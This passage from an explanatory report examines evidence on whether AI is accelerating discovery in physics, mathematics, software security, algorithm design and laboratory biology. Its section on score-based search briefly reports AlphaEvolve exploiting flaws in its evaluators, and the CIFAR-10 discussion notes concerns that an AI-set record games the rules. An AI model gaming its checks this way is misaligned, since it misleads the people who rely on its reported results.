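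The small effect of web access is more surprising, since many of the problems require detailed formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Looking things up could even cause errors. Opus copied starting values from a published paper although the problem specified different ones, which it didn't do without the web.

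Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result using known techniques. Contributors often took a calculation from a recent paper and changed some of its parameters. Supervisors have traditionally given such exercises to new graduate students, and some of the results would be publishable. The problems are harder than olympiad problems and much closer to physicists' daily work, but someone had already solved each of them.

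Averages can also hide large differences within a field. In *PHYRD* (2026), another test based on theoretical physics research, GPT-5.6 Sol answered all seven parts of one particle-physics task without looking anything up, but only two of the six parts of another.

### Problems newer than the models

A group led by Neil Thompson of MIT, with Gabriel Manso and Claudio Mayrink Verdun, tested six OpenAI models, from o1 to GPT-5.5, on problems that scientists had chosen for their own reasons. The problems came from papers published between December 2025 and May 2026, and the models had no internet access. La Nación's *Crece la capacidad de la IA para resolver problemas científicos* reports that the solutions appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended, so no model could have learned them. The best models' success rate rose from about 2% in mid-2024 to about 35% in mid-2026.

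The study lists probability, statistics, economics, high-energy physics, gravitation, cosmology and quantum physics as fields that AI could change the way it has changed mathematics. A theorist in any of these fields can finish a problem at a desk. The list includes no laboratory chemistry or biology, so the rise from 2% to 35% is weak evidence about either.

The gap between 35% here and 98% on TheoPhysEval is partly due to the model, since Astra is newer than GPT-5.5, and probably partly due to the questions. A physicist who changes the number of dimensions in an old calculation knows that the old method will more or less work, whereas the work in a new paper has usually required something that earlier papers did not do. Manso also warns that a model can easily mark an answer correct when a closer look at the full solution raises doubts.

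All of these problems had solutions by the time the researchers used them. *OpenFrontiers*, the October 2026 collection of open research problems, shows how hard it would be to build a similar test from unsolved questions outside mathematics. Of its 12,151 problems, 93.4% are mathematical. Another 339 are in physics, 285 in computer science and 70 in machine learning, and no other field has more than 36.

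The imbalance arises partly because the compilers' largest sources are mathematical databases, but the subjects also differ. Mathematicians keep lists of open questions precise enough that everyone can agree when somebody has answered one. Biologists would struggle to write a one-sentence version of "why do animals sleep?" whose answers a program or even a referee could mark.

The OpenFrontiers benchmark contains only mathematics problems, 110 that people or AI systems solved in 2026 and 90 that remain open. AI supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110. Seven agents attempted a selection that included 40 of the solved problems, and a proof counted only if it passed two Lean checkers. No agent solved more than seven problems without internet access, but the best solved 27 with it, nearly always after finding the published solution.

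AI systems had solved many such problems during the year, but an ordinary agent on a standard budget could seldom solve them. The agents also tended to give up on hard problems before their time ran out.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests AI on 82 unsolved questions from mathematics and theoretical physics. Astra solved the most, according to every AI model that judged the answers. No human experts have confirmed the results, and the judges may all miss the same errors. Because the benchmark includes only questions with checkable answers, its physics questions come from the most mathematical parts of the subject, and it can't show how AI handles the rest.

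### New results in theoretical physics

Several well-known physicists now use AI in published research. Nathaniel Craig used it on a problem connected to the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. Sky News Arabia reports that a model suggested another way to handle quantities that come out infinite in some calculations. Chandra and colleagues also cite a paper by Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi on jamming, the point at which a loose packing of grains becomes rigid. The paper proves a relation between the numbers that describe how a material behaves near that point.

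Physicists led that work, but Claude has worked more independently on a calculation in particle theory. Theorists predict how particles scatter by adding up ever finer corrections, which they count in "loops", and each extra loop is much harder to calculate than the last. Claude carried the calculation to nine loops. Chandra and colleagues cite this as a well-defined problem that an agent solved autonomously. Anthropic also says that Claude has solved an open problem about black holes.

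The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons discusses a case in which about $1,000 of AI work produced "a significant next step in an ongoing research program". The work followed a difficult but known recipe, and he says the best scientific AI systems can now follow such recipes consistently. He adds that this kind of result is little evidence of whether AI can achieve field-defining breakthroughs.

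AI has also become useful for checking and recreating old work. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty TheoPhysEval solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he now sends Astra one of his past papers every day and gets comments on nearly all of them. A Turkish physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to recreate the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand.

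These examples come from people who chose to talk about them, and none includes a success rate. The number of papers is a broader but crude measure. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that submissions to the main online archive for high-energy theory grew by about 30% in 2026, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%.

More physics papers do not necessarily mean more progress in physics. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who had ChatGPT and Claude propose ideas in high-energy physics, pick one and write a paper together. The models finished the draft within hours, but people then spent weeks checking it.

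Nobody has yet credited an AI agent with a major discovery in physics. 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts physics about six to 12 months behind mathematics. That is plausible for calculations, where TheoPhysEval shows the same rapid improvement. For the rest of physics, the estimate depends on AI progressing as it has in mathematics, and the forerunner and special-case readings differ on whether it will.

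### Choosing the question

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, described the difference between calculating and doing research in a guest post for Anthropic in October 2026. NDTV Profit reports that Claude reproduced results from one of his papers in about 20 minutes, although the coding had originally taken him weeks. If "weeks" means three 40-hour working weeks, Claude was about 360 times faster. However, Schwartz had already chosen the question and shown that the approach worked, and the comparison leaves out that work.

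To find something new, Schwartz then built a set of tools for exact calculations, which Claude used to look for connections between physics and other fields, including ecology and population genetics. One result was a mathematically precise model in ecology that experts found unremarkable. The work produced something that looked interesting only after a specialist reframed the question. Schwartz concludes that scientists still need to supply "taste", a sense of which questions are worth answering.

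Chandra and colleagues noticed the same weakness. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a physicist might find dull. A good researcher who finds a problem too hard will look for an easier one that is just as interesting, but the agents seldom did this well either.

Chandra and colleagues say that they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences. Physicists also disagree about which questions are interesting, and people who have spent their careers developing taste may be quick to find it missing in a machine. A better test would be to have physicists rate proposed questions without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, then check a few years later which ones had led to further work.

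Taste also covers more than picking topics from a list. Chandra and colleagues describe a theorist as first constructing a theory of some part of the world, then finding a good question to ask about it, then turning the question into a definite calculation. Their test starts once the calculation has been defined, and FrontierScience and CritPt also supply ready-made questions.

Until now, physicists have developed this judgement largely by doing calculations. Suvrat Raju, who helped to organise TheoPhysEval, has paused taking new doctoral students, and Chandra and colleagues say that supervisors can no longer assign problems like theirs as a way to reach an original result. If AI takes over the calculations before it acquires this judgement, physics will need another way to teach it to people.

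### When a correct derivation is wrong about the world

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. That is enough in mathematics, because mathematicians agree on the axioms. In physics, some premises are claims about nature, which a proof checker cannot verify.

Mercury's orbit is a good example. Take a single planet circling the Sun, and ask how far the point of its closest approach shifts each time round. Newton's law of gravity gives an exact answer of zero, because the planet retraces the same ellipse for ever. Einstein's general relativity gives, to a very good approximation, a shift of

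Δ*φ* = 6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)]

radians per orbit, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the ellipse and *e* a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to about five ten-millionths of a radian per orbit, or 43 arcseconds per century.

Lean could certify both derivations, since each follows correctly from its own theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the pull of the other planets can explain. That measurement is evidence against Newton's premise that proof checking could not have provided.

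A correct number does not establish a theory either, because a different theory might give the same number. Science 2.0 calls Einstein's result for Mercury a "postdiction", since astronomers had measured the shift in the planet's orbit before he explained it. The result still impressed physicists, because he had not adjusted the theory to fit the measurement. But they also wanted a prediction of something not yet measured, and he supplied one with the bending of starlight.

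This distinction matters more when theories become easy to produce. An AI system trained on the literature can use the figure of 43 arcseconds and keep generating theories until one matches it. Suppose that one wrong theory in 1,000 fits all the existing data. A physicist who proposes three theories in a career will probably never come across one, but a system that proposes a million will find about 1,000, and only new measurements can show that they are wrong. In the generate-and-check model, existing data are a fast and inexpensive verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

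The same limit applies to the Yang–Mills claim. A proof that the theory exists would show that it makes mathematical sense, but physicists believe it describes real forces because of decades of particle accelerator experiments.

Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum theory with general relativity, suffers most from the lack of a verifier. Quantum gravitational effects should become strong at energies around 10¹⁵ times higher than the largest accelerator can reach. Physicists have built several elaborate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment has produced evidence that favors one over the others. According to 虎嗅网, a researcher has used Astra to work out another proposal, which neither an experiment nor a proof checker can test.

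AI could still do a lot for the subject. It might show that an existing theory contradicts itself, which would rule the theory out without any experiment, or find a consequence of a theory that current instruments could measure. Astra now excels at well-defined calculations of this kind, but a person or some later system would have to think of the right thing to calculate.

In biology the premises are usually much rougher. A textbook model of a population of size *N* is

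d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *r* is the growth rate when numbers are small and *K* is the largest population the habitat can support. One can prove that any population that starts above zero approaches *K*. Real populations often don't, because *K* changes with the weather, predators arrive and diseases spread. An ecologist who wants to know how many voles will live in a meadow next spring learns little from a proof about the equation, and would do better to find out what controls *K* in that meadow. That takes fieldwork, and it has to wait for the spring.

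## Rates of discovery in mathematics, software security and algorithm design

A programmer can find out within minutes whether a new version of a program runs faster, while an ecologist may have to wait a season for a result. If quick, reliable checking were all AI needed, new records for fast algorithms should now be appearing unusually often. Under the special-case reading, progress should also be fast wherever an automatic test scores the result.

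In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that people were reporting software vulnerabilities much faster than in 2025 and probably solving mathematical problems faster too. They found no clear change in records for algorithms.

### What METR counted

METR defines a discovery as any advance in public knowledge, including a more efficient version of an existing algorithm. In software security, the researchers counted published vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). In mathematics, they mainly counted solutions to problems on existing lists, and in algorithm design, they tracked the best score on a fixed test. They plotted every series they could find, which for algorithms meant seven problems with relatively dense histories of past scores.

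METR chose January 2026 as the point at which AI's effect might become visible, then looked for a change of slope in each chart. It included every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI, so the counts reflect both people working faster with AI's help and anything else that changed in 2026. METR calls its conclusions "very loose observations". AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

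### Vulnerabilities and solved problems

Reported vulnerabilities have risen substantially in all four products below. cURL is a tool for transferring data over the internet, and OpenSSL is a library that encrypts it.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
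| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Little of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft is credited to AI. Even without the AI-credited vulnerabilities, Firefox's discovery rate would have more than doubled. Either many finders didn't mention that they had used AI, or people were also searching harder with older methods, perhaps because they feared what attackers would find.

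The rate of discovery was harder to measure in mathematics. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint archive arXiv in July, up from 377 in January, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. The rise may also be unusual, since *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) found at most a slight and recent acceleration in papers outside AI.

METR also checked five lists of open problems and counted three solutions with AI's help in 2026. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and the others were a problem and half of another from a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green. People had been solving just under two of Green's problems a year. Counting the half and one problem that other mathematicians solved, the list produced three solutions in about eight months, when the old rate would predict *λ* = 1.24. If solutions arrive at random,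 then

P(three or more) = 1 − e^(−*λ*)(1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2) ≈ 13%.

That is weak evidence of a speed-up, as METR says. The longer list of Erdős problems shows a clearer jump in 2026, but METR had to infer the solution dates from the dates of cited papers, and the website's maintainer warns against using his records this way. The inferred dates also show a rise in 2024 that METR can't explain.

Results since August have made the case for mathematics much stronger. METR had set aside the Millennium problems because only one had been solved since 2000, which was too few to use. Proofs for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis followed in September and November, and OpenAI claimed 372 groups of results in October.

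### Seven records for algorithms

| Series | What improves | History up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Five records credited to AI, acceleration unclear |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | Latest accepted record set by AI, acceleration unclear |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | Steady gains since 2013 |
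| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver for planning problems | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public set of such problems | Active, but no faster than before |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed Wikipedia file | No new record since October 2023 |
| Matrix multiplication | Proved limit on how the work grows with the size of the matrices | Tiny improvements, the last in 2024 |

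The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model fastest on eight H100 chips until it predicts text to a fixed accuracy. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds.

That history makes an effect in January 2026 hard to see. In 2024 the record time fell by roughly 29% a month, mostly because contributors added techniques already known elsewhere. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it then stayed near three minutes until July 2025 before dropping to 2 minutes 20 seconds. It fell by about 8% a month during that drop and about 9% a month from then until March 2026. Progress sped up, but months before METR's chosen date. METR considers it conceivable that people were using AI without saying so.

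The first four AI-credited records also list a human contributor, and nobody has disclosed how much that person did. One system, Station, found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the code ignored one of its settings. METR classed all four contributions as shallow or moderate. None resembled Muon, a training method that a person invented for the contest and that developers of much larger models later adopted. However, four recent human records picked at random would have looked much the same.

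In the CIFAR-10 contest, programs compete to learn, in the shortest time, to sort small pictures with 94% accuracy on a single chip. A system built by the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. The organisers have not accepted a later claim of 1.828 seconds, and METR notes concerns that the entry games the rules. Neither gain is exceptional compared with earlier gains in the contest.

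Some of the other series could hardly have shown a change. Gurobi publishes its figures once a year and had none yet for 2026. Matrix multiplication lacks the easy automatic scoring that makes the comparison interesting, because each improvement has required a proof. METR's finding of "no clear acceleration" therefore rests on a few series and doesn't show that nothing changed.

### Searching against a numerical score

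The lack of change is surprising because AI systems have repeatedly shown that they can improve a score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain how AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for several of its 67 problems:

1. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that gives each program a score.
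2. A language model rewrites some of the better programs.
3. The evaluator runs the new versions and scores them.
4. The best ones become the starting point for the next round.

AlphaEvolve usually writes programs that search for a mathematical object instead of writing down the object itself. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a quick search through millions of candidates.

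The score AlphaEvolve optimizes has to reward near misses. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score based on distances worked better than one that counts touching pairs, because the count doesn't change when two cylinders move closer together without touching. AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in evaluators. For example, if an evaluator checked a function only at selected points to confirm that it was positive, the function could be negative between them.

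People's advice made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. On a problem about small sets of points in a finite grid, the system fell well short of the best known construction, but it eventually matched that construction after the researchers told it only that one of that size was possible. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at results "already within reach of current mathematics" and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

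AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't change during the search. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, instead kept training an open model on the single problem it was trying to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, makes 25,600 attempts in 50 rounds and costs about $500 per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore tries to raise

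*J* = log E[e^(*βR*)],

where *R* is the reward, E is the average over attempts and *β* controls how strongly the best attempts count. Suppose one strategy always earns 1, while another earns 2 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.2. With *β* = 5, however, *J* is 5 for the first and about 7.7 for the second, so training favours the risky strategy.

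On one type of graphics chip, the method cut the running time of a program used in protein prediction to 2,198 microseconds, less than half the 4,531 of the best human entry. It also improved a bound on a 1955 problem by Erdős and set records in a programming contest and in cleaning up biological data. It set no record on a second mathematical inequality, on circle packing or on another chip-programming contest. METR describes the paper as advancing the frontier on "every problem we attempted", but that phrase refers to the problems the researchers reported.

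### Why the records may have changed so little

Diminishing returns are one possible explanation, since the easiest improvements may be gone. In separate work on nanoGPT, METR (2026) tested this by interviewing two leading contributors and using an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. A 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, and this cost stayed roughly constant while the training time fell from three minutes to about one and a half. These estimates are rough, but they don't suggest that people are running out of improvements.

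AI agents reached diminishing returns sooner than people did. METR gave agents up to $10,000 each to improve on a March 2026 record. After retesting, the two best had improved it by about 1.5% and 1%, whereas the same money would have paid for human work that improved it by about 4%. The comparison favours people because it leaves out their computing costs and the published research they drew on, and because METR's setup wasted computing. Still, the contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

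Too little effort may explain why AI has found few improvements in algorithm design, though this fits Stockfish better than nanoGPT. Only one accepted change to Stockfish credits a language model. All the human labour behind nanoGPT's records up to April 2026 was worth only about $250,000, whereas Anthropic has pledged up to $100 million of AI use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. But AI agents have also worked on nanoGPT at length. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks and about 14,000 chip-hours on a version of the contest that counts training steps, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%.

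A record can also stall because the best possible score is close. This probably applies to circle packing, where the task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover and the system in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) all reached the same total to six decimal places. A nearby limit does not explain why progress stalled on nanoGPT. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the best of 18 models cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 without internet access, but people had already reached 2,600. The agents missed available improvements, and none of them produced a fundamentally new method.

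Part of the contrast may come from comparing counts with records. A minor vulnerability adds one to the count, but a program slightly slower than the record adds nothing. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem brings a gain drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%. The expected best of *n* attempts is then

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)%,

which is 5.2% for 100 attempts and 7.5% for 1,000. Ten times as many attempts would give ten times as many findings but raise the best gain by less than half. The effect is weaker for nanoGPT, because contributors build on each other's records.

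The data may also be too early or incomplete. None of the public series runs past early August, and METR's *Notes* page listed no follow-up on 22 November. Companies may keep faster training methods secret. Google DeepMind has said that AlphaEvolve cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%, and OpenAI reported that work by GPT-5.6 Sol made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Secrecy could hide progress in AI training, but it is a less plausible explanation for the results in chess programs or file compression. The seven series also don't measure theoretical advances. OpenAI's October disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns what algorithms can do, but it would not by itself change any of these records.

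The narrow range of the agents' ideas explains their record on nanoGPT, the contest with the best evidence, better than a lack of effort or room for improvement does. Easy automatic scoring let them test thousands of variations but didn't give them a new method to test.

### What the counts leave out

A count of discoveries ignores their importance, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds no more to it than the solution of a neglected Erdős problem. In cURL, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of vulnerabilities reported rose 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks rose 10%. However, attacks often come long after disclosure.

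The size of an improvement is also a poor guide to its importance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any score above the previous best, and call it more significant the larger the difference. On the Erdős problem, they lowered the upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The proved lower bound is 0.379005, so this closed about 2.5% of the gap, but a mathematician can't judge from that percentage whether the new construction contains a useful idea.

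Lists of discoveries also omit failures. The nanoGPT contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, and the teams behind the AI-credited records haven't published how much computing they used. A field could double its discoveries by using ten times as much computing, and the count would look like a gain in productivity.

A count of discoveries also doesn't show how soon people would have made them without AI. Suppose a program contains 120 flaws and people normally find 12 a year. If AI helps them find 60 this year, the rate rises fivefold, but only 60 flaws remain, so the rate must eventually fall unless programmers add new ones. People would have found some of this year's 60 next year anyway, while others might have gone unnoticed for a decade.

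## Evidence from laboratories: surveys, a randomised trial and case reports

In September 2026, the month of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, a report from Google and MIT found that many scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Biology and chemistry have no running counts of discoveries like those METR used for software flaws. The evidence is mostly surveys, a randomised trial of beginners and individual cases, many of which come from companies that sell AI.

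### The Google and MIT study

In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues set out to measure how scientists use AI and how it changes their work. Fifteen of the 18 authors list an affiliation with Google or Google DeepMind, and the other three list MIT FutureTech, a research group. Google sells AI to scientists, so the paper's findings about benefits deserve more caution than its findings about obstacles.

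The team began with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models. Software discarded chats unrelated to work, kept those linked to occupations where research is common, and then picked out the scientific tasks. Scientists mainly asked for general analysis, coding and help with manuscripts. They also used Gemini more than their share of the workforce would predict. But the records can't show whether a discovery followed, and they leave out people who used only ChatGPT or Claude.

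The team also compiled an inventory of 2,690 specialised models, which predict things like protein structures and the weather, and looked at how often papers cite them. Heavy citation suggests that researchers find these models useful, so a study of chatbots alone would miss much of what AI does in science. Citation is weaker evidence that the models' predictions were right, since a paper can cite a model to criticise it.

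Only the survey covered effects. The 637 American and British researchers surveyed reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research. In a 40-hour week, that means doing in 33 hours what used to take 40, or working about 1.2 times as fast. However, the researchers had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the survey team recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users.

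Checking AI's output takes up some of the time saved. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, a researcher who spends a quarter of them on checking gains just over five. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), researchers in the life and health sciences reported the highest share, because checking in those fields can mean doing an experiment.

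About 44% of the researchers said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. For 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A simple model shows why a backlog can grow without any increase in discoveries. Suppose a laboratory thinks of *h* hypotheses a month and can test *c* of them, and a share *q* of those it tests turn out to be true. As long as *h* is larger than *c*,

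monthly growth of the backlog = *h* − *c*, and confirmed hypotheses per month = *cq*.

The second expression does not depend on *h*, the number of ideas. If AI raises *h* from five to 15 a month while the laboratory can still test only four, the backlog grows by 11 a month instead of one, and the number of confirmed hypotheses stays the same. Extra ideas help only if the laboratory can pick better ones to test, which raises *q*.

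The survey can't show whether that is happening. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half the researchers also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which could raise *q* while making each confirmed result less interesting. And the survey had no comparison group without AI. Scientists have probably always had more ideas than time, so some of these backlogs would have grown anyway.

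Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) had raised the same concern two months earlier. Based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, it calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

### A randomised trial with novices

A randomised trial assigns people at random to work with or without AI, so nobody has to guess how they would have done without it. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory biology with or without AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

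Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√[0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76] ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range therefore runs from about nine points worse with AI to six points better. Expressed as a ratio, AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or nearly tripled it. These are rough calculations, because the counts are so small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had.

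The trial is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models had turned beginners into competent laboratory workers. Even at the top of the range, nearly nine in ten people in the AI group would have failed.

The randomised trial provides much less evidence about experts than about novices. A novice may fail because of clumsy pipetting or a contaminated dish, which good advice can't easily prevent, whereas an expert has already mastered the handwork. Experts can also spot a bad suggestion. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, has compared AI-generated protocols to recipes, and an experienced cook gets more out of a vague recipe than a beginner does. But experts may gain less than novices from some kinds of help, because they already know much of the information a model could provide.

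The trial also tested models that were old by late 2026, by which time AI had become much better at mathematics. Its help with laboratory work may not have improved as much, but a trial of the older models can't show whether it did.

### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and announced the group's first discovery on 23 September. The group was studying reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. RNA is a molecule chemically similar to DNA that cells use as a working copy of their genes. Biotechnology depends heavily on reverse transcriptases, and many of them have no known function.

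*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, in which about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, identified about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these down to about 20.

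An agent examining the DNA around one of the genes, in a virus that infects bacteria, noticed a stretch of about 200 letters that repeated at regular intervals. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists had also first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat. A conventional search program sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it would have missed these repeats unless programmed to look for them. Yoon and colleagues named the new family ART.

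Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". People chose the enzyme family, set up the agents and did the experiments. If they gave no hints about where to look within that family, the discovery would be autonomous in the same sense as Aletheia's Erdős solutions.

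Four days after the announcement, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed that account. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The dispute is partly about who found the repeats first and partly about what Claude can do. If the Copenhagen team knew about the repeats first and Claude found them independently, the team deserves priority, but Claude still showed that it could spot an anomaly nobody had told it about. If the team's chats had somehow reached Claude's training data, Claude might have relied on recall, and the discovery would be poor evidence that it could find another such system.

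Yoon and colleagues have some evidence for the first possibility. Their session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and they trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The agent therefore probably saw the pattern in the data. Something from training may still have made it more inclined to look closely at this gene, since a transcript doesn't record everything that influenced the model.

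Outsiders could learn more from the dates of the Copenhagen chats and from Anthropic's records of which conversations it used for training. A cleaner test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the team first mentioned the system. A similar dispute arose in mathematics the same month, when Buckmaster questioned how much OpenAI had known about his work with Alpöge. In both cases, the AI company holds most of the records that could settle the dispute.

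Even if Anthropic's account is right, the finding may have reached the public only slightly sooner than it otherwise would have. A Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, and the Copenhagen team may already have found the same system as Claude. The article quotes CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang calling the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks released by Anthropic. No other scientists had yet reviewed the preprint.

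### From a pattern in DNA to a treatment

One hypothesis from the enzyme work, that cells copy the repeats into separate small pieces of RNA, is small enough to follow from proposal to result. The first three rows of the table cover it, and the others show what researchers would have to do before the discovery could help anyone.

| Step | State of the work | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the repeats | Done in 21 hours | AI, where an expert would need weeks or months by Anthropic's estimate |
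| Look for the RNA in old data | Found in an infection experiment from 2022 | Analysis, because another laboratory had already done the experiment |
| Test the repeats outside the virus | Found again in *E. coli* bacteria | Growing the bacteria and measuring their RNA |
| Test whether the enzyme works | Not yet shown | Making the protein and measuring its activity |
| Find out what the system does for the virus | Unknown | Further infections and measurements |
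| Use it in gene therapy | Speculative | Tests in cells and animals, then months or years with patients |

Anthropic's scientists avoided one experiment by using existing data. The researchers who ran the 2022 study had recorded the RNA in infected bacteria at several stages, but had not studied this system. In those data, Anthropic's scientists found many small RNA molecules from the repeats. They then put the repeats into *E. coli*, without the rest of the virus, and saw small RNAs again. The project took at most about six months, since the group had formed only that spring.

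Biology has a lot of data that nobody has fully examined, and AI can search it with little effort. But researchers can use old measurements to answer only the questions those measurements cover. Nobody had measured whether this enzyme copies RNA into DNA, so the next step needs new laboratory work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. If AI saved two months on the search, and turning the finding into an approved therapy takes ten years, AI has shortened the total time by less than 2%. To make much difference to patients, it would also have to improve the later steps or provide many more starting points.

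Some of the later delays have nothing to do with experiments. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists ethics approval for work on people and animals, biosafety approval for dangerous microbes, and legal agreements between universities over data and materials, all of which can take many months. Revisions after peer review can take years. AI could help write the applications, but the committees and journals would also have to change how they work.

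### A robot laboratory in Berkeley

At the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run together, robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the results with X-rays. An AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next experiment. According to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), the laboratory completes this cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

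It often breaks down for mundane reasons, such as a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an ingredient running out, and the robots can't always recover. When they can't, the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

A more serious failure occurred in interpreting the results. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the lab had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal corrected the paper about two years later. In the generate-and-check model, the robots had lowered *v*, the cost of a test, without lowering *f*, the chance of accepting a wrong answer. A laboratory that runs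 100 times as many tests at the same error rate produces 100 times as many false results.

The A-Lab also works on materials that suit robots. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated laboratories in software, told Hall that physical automation is still mostly confined to some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. The 100-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much robots could speed up cancer research, for example, where a team may have to wait for tumours to grow in mice. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

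### Two attempts at new drugs

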